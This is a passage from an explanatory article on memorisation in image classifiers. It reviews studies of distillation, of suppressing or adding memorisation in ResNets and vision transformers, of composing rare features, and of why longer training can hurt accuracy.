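Images whose scores eventually fell tended to be difficult but correctly labelled. Those whose scores kept rising often had wrong labels or showed several objects. This suggests that larger networks learn to predict the difficult images from others, but still have to memorise the bad labels. Lukasik and colleagues identified these differences by looking at examples, so the shares in the table don't measure how many labels were wrong.

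They also trained smaller ResNets to match a ResNet-110's predictions instead of the original labels, a method called *distillation*. The smaller networks memorised less and were more accurate on new images. Of the images that a distilled ResNet-32 memorised less than an ordinary one did, 97.2% had memorisation scores that rose with depth. So reducing memorisation can help if it mainly affects ambiguous and mislabelled images. But the ResNet-110's predictions also contain information about which classes are similar, and this may explain some of the improvement.

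### Suppressing memorisation, or adding it

Becker and colleagues tried to suppress memorisation directly. They gave each training image a second, random label and added an extra output layer to predict it. The layer can succeed only if the network's features identify individual images. By the end of ordinary training on ImageNet, it predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. They then penalised the rest of the network whenever the extra layer succeeded.

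Most of their ImageNet experiments used a vision transformer rather than a ResNet. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and compares them. The effect of suppressing memorisation depended on the data.

| Training data | Network | Effect of suppressing memorisation on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full ImageNet | Vision transformer | Rose by 1.5 points, to 68.5% |
| Small subsets of ImageNet | Vision transformer | No improvement |
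| ImageNet with added label noise | Vision transformer | Rose substantially |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet and vision transformer | Fell |
| ImageNet-LT, classes with few images | Vision transformer | Fell |

ImageNet-LT is a version of ImageNet in which some classes deliberately have few training images. With memorisation suppressed, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images, while accuracy on larger classes improved only in some cases. The long-tail theory predicts the failure on small classes, but the penalty used to suppress memorisation was ten times as strong as the one that worked best on full ImageNet, so some of the harm may come from too much regularisation. The smallest class in full ImageNet has 732 images, so the result applies there only if rare kinds of image within a class behave like rare classes.

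The fall on CIFAR-100 is partly due to near-duplicates shared between its training and test sets. Suppression did less harm on a version of the dataset without them.

The improvement on full ImageNet fits the view that memorising does more harm than good there, but it is not conclusive. The penalty acted on the last of the transformer's 12 layers, and some of the memorisation moved to earlier layers. When Becker and colleagues suppressed memorisation at the output of every layer, test accuracy did not improve. Their measure also differs from Feldman's, so lowering one does not necessarily lower the other. On CIFAR-100, the two had a correlation of only 0.08 across images, because a network's features can identify an image even if the network would have predicted its label without training on it.

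*ResMem* (2023) took the opposite approach and added memorisation to small ResNets. It combined each network with a lookup of the most similar training images, so that the combination fitted every training label. For an 8-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, this improved accuracy more when the training set was larger. The network has only about 68,000 parameters, so it could not fit large training sets by itself. The result suggests that memorisation can help a network that leaves many training images unfitted, but ResNet-50 may behave differently because it can memorise most of ImageNet without a lookup.

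### Rare features in new combinations

In Feldman's theory, memorising an image helps a model classify other images of the same kind. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) showed that memorisation can also help with new combinations of rare features.

Suppose the correct answer for an input is the sum of its features' values, and a model has learned from many examples that a common feature is worth 2. One training example has this feature and rare feature A, and its answer is 5. Another has the common feature and rare feature B, and its answer is 1. If the model fits both examples, it learns that A is worth 3 and B is worth −1. It can then predict 4 for a new input with all three features, even though A and B never appeared together in training.

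Errors combine in the same way. If the first answer should have been 4 instead of 5, every later prediction involving A will be too high by 1. Zhou and colleagues studied a linear model whose training answers contain random errors of variance σ². They proved that, on an input with t features that each appeared once, the additional squared error is at most about tσ².

They also trained ResNets to add up three handwritten digits, with 9 as the rarest digit. A ResNet that processed each digit separately handled new combinations well, but one that processed all three as a single image did much worse. They then added characters from other alphabets, with each character appearing only once in training. The network that processed each symbol separately could handle inputs containing two of these characters, but only if it had memorised its training data, which strong weight decay prevented.

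An ordinary ResNet processes an ImageNet photograph as a single image, so it may not combine rare features as easily. But the experiment shows another way an image that looks useless during training can help later.

### If memorising helps, why does longer training hurt?

In Feldman's basic model, where all labels are correct, fitting every training image is the best strategy. The long-tail theory alone therefore explains why ImageNet needs more memorising than CIFAR-10, but not why a ResNet gets worse as it memorises more. Wrong labels can explain the harm, but the mislabelled images are in the training set from the start, as are the rare images that are useful to memorise. Accuracy would rise and then fall only if the useful images had more effect early in training and the mislabelled ones had more effect later.

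Feldman and Zhang's results are compatible with this order because their ImageNet networks trained for only 100 epochs. An image that a ResNet first fits at epoch 300 would have scored near 0 in their study, because networks would have misclassified it whether or not they had trained on it. The images that Feldman and Zhang found useful on balance are therefore ones that a network memorises within a training run of roughly normal length. Their results do not cover the images that networks fit during the next several hundred epochs, when accuracy falls.

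Beyer and colleagues found that removing images with suspect labels helped more the longer the networks trained. This suggests that the harmful images hurt performance late in training, though the filter probably also removed some difficult, correctly labelled images.

The way gradients add up is another reason to expect this order. Gradients from other dog images help a network fit the correct label to a dog in a costume, because the images share some features, but they work against fitting the label "cat" to an ordinary photograph of a dog. According to Feldman's theory, mislabelled images of common kinds are also the ones that are harmful to memorise. The gradient argument does not distinguish an isolated image with a correct label from an equally isolated one with a wrong label, because other images do little to help or hinder fitting either.

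Two studies of learning speed do not separate mislabelled images from unusual ones. Jiang and colleagues found that images with low consistency scores take longer to learn, but those images include both kinds. Kozal and colleagues recorded the point in training after which a network always classified each image correctly, and found that it correlated only moderately with the image's memorisation score. Images with similar scores can therefore be learned at different times, but Kozal and colleagues did not check whether the ones learned later had wrong labels.

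Lukasik and colleagues' results come closest to separating the two groups, because bad labels were common among the images that larger ResNets memorised more. Longer training might have a similar effect, since it also lets a network fit more of its data. But they varied depth, not training time, and larger networks still did better overall on CIFAR-100.

None of these studies measured separately when networks memorise useful rare images and when they memorise wrong labels. Feldman and Zhang's method could do so if an experimenter saved each network at several points in a 900-epoch run and calculated the memorisation scores and influences at each point. If the order explains the decline, images that a ResNet memorises before about epoch 100 should mostly have positive influences on test images, and those it memorises later should mostly have negative ones. Feldman and Zhang's eight-GPU machines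 took half an hour per epoch. At that speed, training 2,000 networks for 900 epochs would take 900,000 machine-hours. Using 400 networks, as Lukasik and colleagues did, would reduce this to 180,000 hours but make the scores less precise.
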